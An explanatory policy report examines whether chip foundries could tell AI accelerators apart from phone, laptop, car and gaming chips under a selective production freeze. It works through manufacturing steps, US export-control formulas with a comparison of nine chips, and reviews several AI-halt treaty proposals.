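# Telling AI accelerators apart from general-purpose chips at the foundry

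## How is a chip ordered and made, and what makes one an AI accelerator?

A semiconductor foundry manufactures chips designed by its customers. The largest, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), does not design or sell chips under its own name. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Some of these were AI accelerators, chips built mainly for the large matrix multiplications that train and run AI models. Most were other chips, such as processors for phones, laptops, servers, cars and televisions.

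Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government that wanted to stop the growth of AI computing power could try to do it at the foundry. It could order a selective freeze, under which foundries refuse AI accelerators but keep making everything else, or a full halt, which stops all production on the newest manufacturing technology. A selective freeze would do far less damage, but it works only if someone can tell the chips apart before the factory makes them. Most of the evidence on whether this is possible comes from US export controls. Those controls are meant to keep certain chips from China, a narrower aim than stopping their manufacture everywhere, so the evidence applies only partly.

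### From design to packaged chip

A chip begins at a design company, where engineers decide what it should do, describe that behaviour in a specialised language, and use software to turn the description into a network of logic gates and then into a layout. The layout represents the circuit's transistors and wires as geometric shapes arranged in layers (*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, 2019). Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

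The design company knows what the chip is for, and some outsiders may too, because designers license ready-made blocks from other firms and sometimes contract out part of the work. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chips from theft, notes that a design house may have an outside service do the physical layout and return the final file. TSMC's listed partners include 37 suppliers of ready-made blocks and 29 design centres. They also include eight "value chain aggregators", firms that take smaller customers' designs through production, so the company that places the order is not always the one that conceived the chip.

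The foundry is involved well before it receives a finished design. Engineers design each chip for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres (7, 5, 3 and so on, with smaller numbers for denser transistors). They work from the foundry's process design kit, which describes what its machines can print and how the resulting transistors behave. The foundry can therefore know early which node a customer plans to use and which of the foundry's own circuit blocks the customer has licensed.

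The customer then hands the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) places this step after a last round of checks on power, timing and layout. The design is sent as a file in a standard format called GDSII. The foundry then runs its own checks, which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* describes as confirming that the shapes in the file obey the rules of the manufacturing process. For instance, a wire must not be too thin or too close to its neighbour. These checks test whether the factory can print the design, and both phone processors and AI accelerators have to pass them.

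A foundry knows who signed the contract and can ask questions, so Tom's Hardware overstates the case when it goes on to claim that TSMC can at no point determine who developed a chip or where it will end up. TSMC says more narrowly, in its annual report for 2025, that its place in the supply chain limits its view of how and by whom the final products are used, and that foundries may be unable to verify independently the features and performance on which export controls depend. The statement appears in a list of business risks, and TSMC has an interest in making it because it may face penalties for a customer's deception. It still fairly describes what a foundry routinely receives, which is a very large drawing and the customer's account of it.

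The layout the foundry receives is complete, though, which is why hardware security researchers worry about foundries. *EVHA* (2022), a paper on malicious changes to chips, points out that a foundry has full access to the design file, and *ASSURE* (2020) warns that a rogue employee could work out from it what the circuit does. Designers have developed defences, such as splitting a chip between two foundries or adding gates that stay locked until the designer installs a secret key after manufacture. All this work assumes a determined thief with one valuable target, whereas a compliance office would have to sort thousands of designs. It would also have to get past the foundry's own secrecy, since TSMC lets only authorised staff see a given customer's engineering and production data. A fuller account from the designer would not settle the matter either. *Verifying International Agreements on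 AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists confirming that a scanned chip layout matches the designer's written description of the hardware as an open research problem.

The foundry or a specialist supplier uses the file to make photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer. Mask makers slightly distort the shapes in the file to cancel out the bending of light. The factory then processes wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes it through a mask, etches away what the pattern leaves bare, and repeats the cycle with other materials, forming the transistors first and then the metal wiring above them. The process has hundreds of steps, almost all of them automated. A technician on the factory floor sees machines and wafer carriers, but nothing that shows what the chip is for.

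The finished wafer holds many copies of the same die, the rectangle of silicon that carries the circuit. It typically goes to another site, often one owned by an outside packaging company (OSAT), where machines cut it up and enclose the good dies in a protective housing with electrical contacts. The packaging company tests the chips, partly at extreme temperatures and voltages. For an AI accelerator, this stage also includes advanced packaging, which joins one or more logic dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supplied by other manufacturers, so closely that they work as one chip. Nvidia's H100, the company's most advanced AI chip in 2024, has one large processor die with six HBM sites around it, and TSMC assembles it with its own CoWoS method.

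The foundry may not know how many dies go into a package, whether HBM sits beside them, or how the finished part behaves under test, but the packaging company does. The packaging company doesn't need the full layout, which the foundry has. When TSMC both makes the wafers and packages the chip, it has both sets of information. When the customer collects wafers in Taiwan and sends them to a packaging company elsewhere, only the customer has both.

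The packaged chips go back to the design company or on to its buyers, who mount them on circuit boards and install the boards in servers. Google keeps its accelerators for its own data centres and rents out their use. No one runs AI software on the chips at full scale until they are installed, when manufacturing is already finished.

### One production line for many products

Nothing in the wafer factory is specific to AI. A process node determines how small the transistors are, how they switch and how many layers of wiring lie above them. Products made on the same node differ mainly in their masks. After finishing a batch of phone processors, a factory can load different masks into the same lithography machines and print AI accelerators, using the same film and etching gases and much the same sequence of steps.

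TSMC's product lists show that AI accelerators share manufacturing processes with many other chips. The company uses its 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre nodes, the newest in volume production in 2025, to make both flagship phone processors and the latest AI accelerators. Across its nodes from 7 down to 2 nanometres, it groups AI accelerators, PC processors, gaming graphics chips, server processors and high-speed networking chips into a single "high performance computing" business. It also qualified a 3-nanometre process for cars at the end of 2025. Each node has variants, some tuned for the highest clock speeds and others for low power. The customer's choice of variant reveals little about whether a chip is an accelerator, because a fast variant also suits desktop processors.

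Even TSMC's accounts do not list AI chips separately. High performance computing brought in 58% of its revenue in 2025 and smartphones 29%, but the larger category includes PCs, tablets, game consoles and base stations as well as AI servers. Sharing factories among a mixed set of customers also evens out swings in demand, which TSMC credits with keeping its factories full. There are no separate AI factories to close, so a selective freeze has to work product by product.

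### What an AI accelerator has more of

Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told the Associated Press that there is no completely agreed definition of an AI chip. CSET's 2020 paper *AI Chips* had applied the term to chips that gain speed and efficiency on AI calculations at the expense of other calculations. That definition fits Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which do little besides the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) fit less well because even the data-centre models keep features for genomics and other work.

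The arithmetic is a better guide. A neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, and a matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose that the input to one layer of a network is a grid with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and that the layer's weights, the numbers the network learned in training, form a grid with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the result combines a row of the input with a column of the weights:

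- top left: 1×5 + 2×7 = 19
- top right: 1×6 + 2×8 = 22
- bottom left: 3×5 + 4×7 = 43
- bottom right: 3×6 + 4×8 = 50

That makes eight multiplications, each followed by an addition to a running total that starts at zero. For two square grids with n rows, the count is n×n×n, which is about 69 billion when n is 4,096, an ordinary size inside a language model.

None of the four entries depends on any other, so four small circuits that each multiply and add could finish the example in two steps, where a single circuit needs eight. Accelerators have many more of these circuits. Google's first TPU, which went into service in 2015, had 65,536 of them in a 256-by-256 array. With each circuit doing one multiplication and one addition per cycle, at 700 million cycles a second, the array could do about 92 trillion operations a second. Matrix multiplication does not need the circuitry for handling unpredictable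 sequences of instructions, which takes up much of the area of a conventional processor core.

The inputs in the example are small enough to write with four binary digits (bits) each, while the totals need up to six. Accelerators likewise multiply short numbers and keep the running total in a longer one. Scientific software commonly works with 64-bit numbers, but neural networks tolerate rounding and often run on 16, 8 or even 4 bits. A simple multiplier has to combine 64 pairs of bits for two 8-bit numbers and 1,024 for two 32-bit numbers, so using shorter numbers leaves room for more units on the same silicon. It also halves or quarters the data that the chip has to move.

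More units also take up more silicon. A lithography machine can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time. The H100's processor die, which has 80 billion transistors, is close to that limit at 814 square millimetres. Designers who need more silicon than one die can provide join several dies in one package. Since 2024, TSMC has made packages with a base 3.5 times the area of a single exposure, and it planned to start volume production at 5.5 times in 2026.

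Memory matters because the arithmetic units can easily run out of numbers to work on. When both grids have 4,096 rows, the chip handles about 50 million numbers for its 69 billion multiplications, so it uses each number more than a thousand times. But when a model writes an answer for a single user, one word at a time, the input is one row, and the chip has to fetch all 16.8 million of the layer's weights to use each of them once. The units sit idle while the weights arrive. HBM shortens this delay, and operators shorten it further by serving many users together, combining their rows into a grid.

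Accelerators have fast links because large models do not fit on one chip. In the small example, one chip could hold the first column of weights and compute 19 and 43 while another held the second and computed 22 and 50. But the next layer needs complete rows, so the chips have to exchange results before either can continue, and again at later layers. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia chips. At that scale, slow links would leave much of the arithmetic hardware idle.

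### The same parts in ordinary chips

Each of these features also appears in chips that no freeze would be meant to stop. Since 2017, Apple's phone processors have included a "neural engine", an array for low-precision multiplication that helps with photographs and speech. TSMC expects demand for on-phone AI features to push more phone chips onto its advanced nodes. Intel's server processors have had matrix units in every core since 2023, though these chips mostly run databases and websites.

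Car chips are harder to classify. The driver-assistance chip that Tesla introduced in 2019 has two arrays of 96 by 96 units and performs about 74 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is four-fifths of the rate of Google's first TPU, which was a data-centre accelerator four years earlier. Any definition based on the amount of computing needs regular revision, because an amount that distinguishes an AI chip in one year can appear in a family car soon afterwards.

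Gaming graphics chips are the most similar to AI accelerators. GPUs were first built to draw images, which, like AI, involves applying the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. IAPS notes that some are now primarily AI chips while others remain optimised for graphics. By Nvidia's published specifications, the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a die with 76 billion transistors against the H100's 80 billion, and TSMC makes both on the same process. Both have matrix units. They differ mainly in memory and in how they connect to other chips. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 3.35 trillion bytes a second, while the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes and reads it at about 1 trillion. Only the H100 has Nvidia's fast link to other GPUs. Nvidia also uses the RTX 4090's die in the L40S, a data-centre product it markets for AI. The foundry therefore makes the same die for gaming and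 AI, and its customer decides later which product each one goes into.

Other chips also have high memory bandwidth, large dies or fast links. Some processors for scientific supercomputers use HBM. The chips that direct traffic in data-centre networks are large and consist largely of fast links, and TSMC is developing a version of CoWoS for them. These chips lack the dense array of multipliers. A phone processor has one, but on a small die with modest memory. An AI accelerator has all of these features, each to a high degree.

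One sign separates AI from other work more cleanly, but it appears only when a chip runs a program, which is too late to help a foundry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a proposal from RAND, a research institute, to measure the share of multiply-and-add operations among all the instructions a computer executes. On the same H100, that share would be high while training a language model and could be low during genomics work.

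### Two ways to be wrong

Any test that sorts chips with overlapping features will sometimes pass an AI chip as an ordinary one or refuse an ordinary chip as an AI one. US rules, for example, set performance thresholds using a chip's operations per second and the ratio of that figure to its area. If a threshold is high, a designer can build an accelerator just below it. Lowering the threshold catches that accelerator, but also some gaming and car chips. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, whereas better information about each design can reduce both.

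The harm from wrongly approving a design is proportional to the size of the order. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the H100's, so one mistaken approval followed by an order for 1,000 wafers would yield about 60,000 dies, minus the defective ones. Wrongful refusals add up across products. If a test misclassified 1% of ordinary designs and a foundry applied it to as many products as TSMC makes, it would block well over a hundred of them. Each would have taken months or years to design, and the same layout would not work on any other node.

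Since January 2025, US regulators have presumed that an advanced logic chip which a foundry or packaging company wants to export is a controlled data-centre chip, unless the company can show otherwise by one of three routes. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), a law firm's note on the rule, links it to the difficulty manufacturers have in classifying the chips they make. When the presumption is wrong under export controls, the company has to apply for a licence or lose a sale to certain countries, but the chip remains legal to make. Under a freeze, the same mistake would keep the chip off the market everywhere. Wrongly passing an accelerator would also be more serious under a freeze, because the chip would breach the freeze wherever it went, while it breaches export controls only if it reaches a forbidden buyer.

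A regulator would also be more likely to hear about chips wrongly refused than about accelerators the test missed. A phone company whose processor the foundry has refused will complain the same day and bring engineers to show that the chip isn't an accelerator. The buyer of a missed accelerator has every reason to keep quiet. A regulator who judged the test by complaints would therefore see mostly wrongful refusals and be tempted to loosen the test.

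## What do proposals for an AI halt ask of chip factories?

Proposals for halting AI range from leaving chip factories almost alone to closing them. Plans in between would restrict factories to authorised designs, cap their output or require them to let inspectors track every AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, compares eight proposals. By its count, six call for tracking chip production, three for factory inspections and two for output caps.

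The comparison does not cover how a factory would recognise a chip it had to track or refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten expect an agreement to specify which chip types it covers. They exclude general-purpose processors (CPUs) and consumer GPUs, which simplifies their analysis but omits the hardest case for a factory, gaming GPUs.

### Limits on use and on design

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, requires the least of chip factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) summarises it as a treaty and a licensing system meant to prevent superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at every mental task) for two decades. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan includes kill-switches and a register of chip locations, but no tracking, cap or inspection at the factory. Its licensing rules start at 100 quadrillion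 operations a second, roughly the combined speed of 100 H100s. A foundry could not apply such a rule, because it makes single dies and does not know how many of them a buyer will connect.

Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes putting the controls inside the chip. Many phones already have circuits that accept only approved software. Similar circuits in an AI chip could confirm its location, restrict which other chips it connects to, and stop it once it had used up a licensed amount of computing. Factories would keep making AI chips as long as the designs included these features, so someone would have to decide which designs need them. Aguirre considers AI hardware recognisable because it is expensive and extremely hard to make. However, the newest phone processors are made on the same production lines, so difficulty of manufacture does not distinguish AI chips from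 them. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for checking such features in new chips as "low", their grade for methods without a working prototype.

*The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) describes a newer plan, a "hardwired pause", which Krueger and a team of 26 researchers set out in a paper. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. A thief or smuggler could not use these chips to train a better model. Telling training chips from inference-only chips is a finer distinction than telling AI chips from ordinary ones, since today's accelerators both train and run models. It might still be easier to enforce, because a factory could work from a list of permitted AI chips instead of a definition of forbidden ones.

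Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, include the general form of this rule among their factory measures. Inspectors would check that a plant makes only authorised designs. If the list of authorised designs covers everything the plant makes, inspectors only have to check that the masks match an approved design, and do not have to know what an AI chip is. But some authority would have to judge every product before listing it, which at TSMC alone means thousands of products. If the list covers only AI chips, a designer can avoid it by presenting an accelerator as something else. Barnett and colleagues do not choose between these versions or explain how the authority would judge a design.

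### Caps and tracking

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), co-written by a member of the campaign group PauseAI, proposes production quotas for high-performance AI chips as part of a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would divide the quotas among their manufacturers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs. Factories would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with actual output and shipping data.

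Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the definition of a high-performance AI chip to the authorities and suggest three possible measures: compute density, memory bandwidth, and scores on a benchmark such as MLPerf, which times chips on standard AI tasks. A benchmark needs a finished chip, so the factory would learn the score only after making the first batch. To know sooner, it would have to trust the designer's figures or work them out from the layout, and the proposal gives no procedure for doing so.

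The most detailed text on factories is the draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing AI. Article II defines AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations", and a bracketed note leaves a more precise definition to an annex. The article also lists GPUs, TPUs and NPUs, and allows for other hardware that people can repurpose for AI. An NPU, or neural processing unit, is what the industry usually calls the AI array in a phone or laptop processor. Read literally, the definition covers gaming cards and arguably most new phones.

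Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "bright line" between AI chips and others. For data centres, they set a limit on computing power instead. Any group of chips that could train or run AI and has more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility, whatever the chips are called. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit equals roughly 50 to 160 PCs, far more than a household owns. A factory has no cluster to measure, and the article on production relies on the undefined term AI chips.

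Article VI of the proposed treaty would put AI chips under international monitoring from the wafer factory through packaging to installation in a declared data centre. Where tracking is not feasible or not in place, "production of AI chips will be halted" until it is. The United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's executive council, could also cap annual output. The cap would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not to build up factories that could quickly equip a country that left the treaty.

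In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say that chip production is harder to monitor than missile production because a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function. But they also call AI chips "easily differentiated" from chips such as smartphone processors, citing AI chips' large HBM capacity and specialised matrix units. These statements can both be true if an inspector sees the completed package. But a wafer factory never handles the HBM, and phone processors also have matrix units. The commentary does not address gaming GPUs.

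The rule for untracked factories is also hard to verify. It requires such a factory to stop making AI chips but lets it continue making phone chips. If inspectors cannot get in, nobody outside can confirm that the factory makes only phone chips, so they can check only a complete halt. Koopmanschap and Barten restate the measure more broadly, saying that all production must stop at a factory that no one can track.

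The draft treaty would also affect ordinary chips. It defines "advanced computer chips" as those made at 28 nanometres or better, a node that entered volume production around 2011. Members could trade non-AI chips of this class freely with each other, but selling them to non-members would require authorisation and tracking. Article VIII also restricts research into better ways of making "AI-relevant chips". This would cover TSMC's work on its next node, because accelerators would use it too. If the treaty's technical body banned that work, phone chips would also stay on the current node.

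### Stopping production

Barnett and colleagues also outline a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI computing hardware. They cite forecasts that the stock of such hardware would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so a moratorium that began soon would prevent most of it from being made. They consider the moratorium easy to verify, because rival states would only have to confirm that no one is producing new cutting-edge chips. That is true if the leading-edge factories are idle, but if they are still making phone processors, the rivals again have to tell chips apart. The paper rates the technological readiness of verifiably shutting down a factory as "high", and that of inspecting a working one as "medium", meaning that it still needs significant effort.

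Scher and colleagues mention a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if tracking proves infeasible. They point out that someone would still have to monitor the factories to make sure they had closed or were making only non-AI chips. Monitors would therefore still need to recognise an AI chip, though they would no longer need to follow each one to a data centre.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the most confident claim that factories could tell AI chips from general-purpose ones. It describes monitoring continued production to exclude specialised AI chips as feasible because the two kinds differ notably, but it gives no method. Its evidence is that AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times faster than consumer CPUs at AI work, a comparison that leaves out gaming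 GPUs. The page describes its ideas as first drafts that no one should treat as authoritative.

Some advocates of a halt would dismantle the supply chain. Governments would buy out the owners of the most advanced factories and of the firms that equip them, close the plants and collect the AI chips already sold. This would remove the need to identify AI chips at the factory, but it would set back phones and laptops by some years along with AI. A temporary shutdown may already be technically possible. PauseAI's *Building the pause button* describes remote kill-switches in the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes and that are used for top-tier AI chips. The switches are mainly a precaution against an invasion of Taiwan. Using them would also stop the machines from printing phone processors.

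Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could, in the worst case, halt production of new chips, because there are only a handful of wafer factories, packaging plants, HBM producers and EUV suppliers. They expect the same concentration to make chip tracking work, so that a halt is unlikely to be necessary. They assess only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. Having few factories makes it easier to close them all or post inspectors at each, but it does not help inspectors decide whether a design is an accelerator.

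### The case for sparing ordinary chips

Governments are more likely to adopt and maintain a selective freeze because it keeps phones, cars and hospitals supplied with chips. Scher and colleagues go further and would let tracked production of AI chips continue, because running existing AI is valuable. They also think this would give countries a reason to join, because members could make and own chips under supervision while outsiders could not buy them.

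Classification may also be easier in practice than the difficulty of defining an AI chip suggests. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that in 2025 most AI chips were made with versions of one TSMC process, probably at two or three plants. A government could therefore stop most current output with a short list of named products and no general definition. Evading the list would require a new design, which takes a year or longer, and then a large order, since frontier training takes thousands of chips. A regulator could examine the few designs with very large orders closely and treat the rest more lightly. None of the proposals spells out this procedure, and it would become less effective as designers learned what the regulator looked for, but the regulator would not have to classify thousands of products correctly from the start.

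### The case for stopping everything

A full halt requires much less trust. Barnett and colleagues suggest using satellite imagery and electricity monitoring to confirm that a factory has shut down. Neither depends on the owner's design files or the honesty of the factory's customers. They add that, as a last resort, one state might impose a moratorium without the others' consent.

A full halt would also leave more time to respond if a country broke the agreement. A foundry that made phone processors during a selective freeze would still have its machines and staff, and could soon return to making accelerators. Scher and colleagues accept that if governments decommissioned existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer supervised production because they expect inspections and the threat of enforcement to deter countries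 from breaking the agreement. They are also not convinced that the extra time is worth losing all AI chips.

Improving software strengthens the argument for a broad halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 16 H100s today would need about five next year, fewer than one after three years, and less than a tenth of one after five years. By MIRI's comparison, a tenth of an H100 is less than a consumer PC. A selective freeze would therefore have to cover more ordinary chips each year to maintain the same level of safety. The draft treaty would ban research that makes training more efficient, but if that ban failed, there would be no purpose in distinguishing AI chips from consumer chips.

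Closing the factories would not solve that problem either, because so many PCs already exist. It would also leave existing accelerators in place. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and estimate that around a million may remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of records. Stopping production would at least limit the search to existing chips, because no new ones could reach a hidden data centre. A selective freeze would have the same effect only if no accelerators left the factories labelled as other chips.

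## Where do performance and density thresholds put the line?

The most detailed definition of an AI chip that companies have had to obey is entry 3A090 of the US Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods that need an export licence for some destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, wrote the entry in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later. The entry sets thresholds for two calculated numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and exempts some chips based on what they were designed for.

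### The two formulas

The wording used here comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The first formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, not that of the running total. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

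Multiplying by the bit length keeps the score roughly stable when designers switch to shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre accelerator from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a score of 4,992. If the scores differ by bit length, the highest counts. The 2022 measure was looser. Companies told the bureau that it relied on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry used inconsistently.

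TPP uses the ordinary, dense performance figure, though data sheets often print a second, larger one for "sparse" work. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications if two of every four weights are zero, and the company advertises double the speed for that case.

The second formula is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area covers every logic die made with non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current stands up as a fin or sheet with the control gate wrapped around it, rather than lying flat in the silicon. Foundries generally use this design at 16 nanometres and below. According to CSET's 2023 analysis of the controls, the applicable area includes on-chip caches but not separate memory stacks such as HBM.

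A processor falls under the entry if it meets any one of these four conditions:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Two rules affected the entry in 2026. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a deadline in one of the entry's notes. The second rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), followed in November. Its summary lists changes to data-centre access, destinations and the presumption that foundries face, but none to the thresholds.

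The limits seem to have been chosen so that the A100 falls just above them. Its TPP of 4,992 is 4% above the first limit. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.04, against a limit of 5.92.

### Why one number was not enough

The 2022 rule had no density limit, so a Chinese company that could not buy an A100 could still buy a larger number of smaller chips and connect them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives this workaround as the reason for adding a density limit. Nvidia's H100, for example, has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres. If a designer split it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, more than three times the density limit.

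Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 would also have caught the small chips. According to CSET, the bureau probably did not stop there because the lower limit alone would have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to control. One such data-centre chip, Nvidia's V100 from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 on 815 square millimetres, a density of about 2.5, so it is not controlled under the density limits. CSET describes density as a stand-in for how advanced a chip is, because newer designs and processes do more work in less area and usually with less electricity.

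That reasoning suits export controls, which aim to keep China some years behind. Exempting the V100 is harder to justify under a freeze, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020.

Because the area excludes planar dies, a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap planar silicon. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 on a 400-square-millimetre die made at 5 nanometres has a density of 7.5, which puts it in the upper tier. If planar silicon counted, adding 600 square millimetres of 28-nanometre die that did little or nothing would reduce the density to 3.0. The designer can still add 16-nanometre silicon, which counts, but that costs more.

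The exclusion creates a gap for chips made wholly from planar silicon. Their applicable area is zero, so the formula produces no density for them and only the 4,800 limit applies. The gap probably matters little today. Google's first TPU, made at 28 nanometres, had a TPP of about 736 on a die of at most about 330 square millimetres. A designer would need more than 2,100 square millimetres of similar silicon to reach 4,800. Designers would have more reason to use the gap in a freeze that lasted many years and covered only the newest nodes.

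### Nine chips against the limits

The table applies both formulas to nine products. Speeds and memory bandwidths come from the manufacturers' published specifications. Apple and Intel do not routinely publish die areas, so the table uses third-party estimates for their chips. The B200's die area is an approximation based on Nvidia's description of the chip as two dies of the largest printable size.

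| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations/s × bits) | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Place under the export limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, data centre, 2024 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | about 8,000 | upper tier |
| Nvidia H100, data centre, 2022 | 989 × 16 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | upper tier |
| Nvidia A100, data centre, 2020 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,039 | upper tier |
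| Nvidia H20, data centre, 2024 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | below both tiers |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, gaming, 2022 | 661 × 8 | 5,290 | 609 | 8.7 | 1,008 | upper tier, lighter treatment |
| Nvidia Thor, car computer, 2025 | about 1,000 × 4 | about 4,000 | unpublished | unknown | 273 | exempt, not for data centres |
| Intel Xeon 8592+, server, 2023 | 249 × 8 at base speed | 1,990 | about 1,530 | 1.3 | 358 | depends on clock speed |
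| Intel Core Ultra 9 288V, laptop, 2024 | 120 × 8 | 960 | about 186 | 5.2 | 137 | below both tiers |
| Apple A18 Pro, phone, 2024 | 35 × 8 | 280 | about 105 | 2.7 | 60 | below both tiers |

The phone processor is the easiest chip to rule out. Apple does not state the bit length of its 35 trillion operations per second, so the table assumes 8 bits, and it counts only the neural engine. Adding the graphics cores would raise the total but leave it far below 1,600. A freeze that used the export limits would not affect phones on today's figures.

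Laptop chips have less room below the 1,600 TPP threshold. Intel adds together the speeds of the processor cores, graphics and AI array to get 120 trillion operations a second for the 2024 chip. It advertises up to 180 trillion for the next generation, released in January 2026, which makes a TPP of 1,440. Another increase of that size would take a thin laptop past 1,600. The 2024 chip's density is already 5.2, almost twice that of the H20, which is an AI accelerator. Density measures how much arithmetic a designer has packed into the silicon, and makers of small, modern chips pack it tightly to reduce cost and extend battery life.

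Car computers come even closer to the thresholds. Tesla's 2019 driver-assistance chip has a TPP of about 590. Nvidia's Thor, which several Chinese car makers have adopted, has about 4,000, or four-fifths of the A100's. Thor's die area is unpublished, but unless it has more than 2,500 square millimetres of logic, its density exceeds 1.6, which is enough for at least the lower tier. It is exempt only because Nvidia sells it for cars and robots.

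One weakness of TPP is that a server processor's score depends on which clock speed is used. Intel says its matrix units perform 2,048 8-bit operations per core per clock cycle. The 8592+ has 64 cores, so at its base clock of 1.9 billion cycles a second it performs 249 trillion operations a second. That gives a TPP of 1,990 and a density of 1.3, outside both tiers. At the 2.9 billion cycles a second that Intel lists for all cores together, TPP is about 3,040 and density 2.0, inside the lower tier. Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P has a TPP of about 4,200 at base speed and about 6,700 at its all-core maximum, and the second figure is well over the top limit. These processors slow down when every matrix unit is busy, so the lower figures are more realistic. But the formula uses the theoretical peak, which is assumed to be the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The entry's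 list of chip types includes graphics, tensor and neural processors but not ordinary server processors, yet its opening words cover any chip with a digital processing unit. Intel also cannot claim that its server processors were not designed for data centres.

Some gaming cards exceed the TPP threshold. The RTX 4090 has a higher TPP than the A100, and its successor, the RTX 5090, reaches about 6,700.

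The H20 ranks below a car computer on TPP alone and below a laptop on performance density. Nvidia designed it to fit within the limits.

### Chips made to fit

The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it had both the equivalent of a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips with a combined speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The second condition reflected the need for fast links in large-scale training, but designers could easily avoid the control by slowing the links. Nvidia cut the speed of the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the chip in China as the A800. It also slowed the links of the H100, which run at 900, and called the result the H800. Both kept the full matrix-multiplication speed of the originals. In the table above, the H800 would have the same TPP and density as the H100.

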